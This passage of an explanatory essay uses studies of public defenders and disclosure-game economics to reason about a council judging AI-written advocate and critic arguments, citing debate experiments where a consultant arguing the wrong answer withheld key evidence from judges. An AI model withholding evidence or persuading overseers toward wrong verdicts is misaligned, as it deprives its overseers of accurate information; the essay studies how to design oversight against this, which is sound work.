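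Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that the appointed lawyers also prepared less, and the flat fee gave them little reason to do more. The closest equivalent for the council would be a critic with less time to search the city's records, rather than one that writes less well. Nobody knows which sentences were deserved, so the better defence may have prevented injustices, caused them or done both.

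Differences among lawyers in the same office look smaller. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied felony cases that a Las Vegas public defender's office had assigned to its lawyers at random. Anderson and Heaton calculate that each extra year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences there by 1.7%, or about four days on an average sentence of seven months. At that rate, it would take more than 18 extra years of experience to match the 31% reduction in average sentences that they estimate for Philadelphia's public defenders.

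The law school a lawyer had attended made no detectable difference, so a good credential was a poor guide to results, much as a general leaderboard is for models. Abrams and Yoon also found that Hispanic lawyers obtained sentences up to 26% shorter than black or white lawyers. Abrams and Yoon think plea bargaining may explain some of the variation in sentences. If part of the variation came from how prosecutors or judges reacted to the lawyers themselves, a council could avoid a similar effect by hiding which model wrote each description.

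Philadelphia may be an extreme case. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%.

### When competition brings out the facts

Unequal skill might matter less than these results suggest, because two parties who want opposite verdicts each have a reason to publish what the other would rather hide. In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed when this works, assuming that the parties can withhold facts but can't falsify them.

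A suspicious and well-informed judge can sometimes learn the truth from one party alone. Suppose the council knows that the vendor has counted the residents the system refuses. A vendor whose system refused nobody would publish that figure, so the council can infer from silence that the system refuses someone. A vendor with only a hundred refusals would then gain by publishing too, because silence would make the council suspect more. The same reasoning applies to each higher number, until only a vendor with the worst possible figure has no reason to publish it, so the council can assume the worst if the vendor stays silent.

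This fails if the council doesn't know that the count exists. Human judges had a similar problem in the consultancies that Khan and colleagues ran. In 74% of their wrong verdicts, the judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. When a consultant offered no contrary evidence, the judges could not tell whether it was hiding some or none existed.

Competition can make up for a less suspicious judge, but only if, whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, at least one party prefers the correct decision and can prove the facts that support it. An advocate and a critic with opposite goals always meet the first part of this condition. If the council is about to approve a city it should reject, the critic wants the city rejected.

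A weak critic fails the second part. It has every incentive to reveal the list of refused residents, but it can't because it never found the list. The council also learns little from its silence, whereas a strong critic's silence is some evidence that the city has no serious hidden fault.

A critic can fail in this way even if it writes as persuasively as the advocate. The remedy is to give the critic better access to the facts. The council could require the vendor to open its records to the critic and to answer a fixed set of questions, including how many people the system refuses and why. This would help most with faults that appear in the records and that someone thinks to ask about.

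Even with all the facts disclosed, the council would have to decide how many refused residents are too many. If its members have no settled view, the more persuasive writer can influence that decision without hiding or inventing anything.
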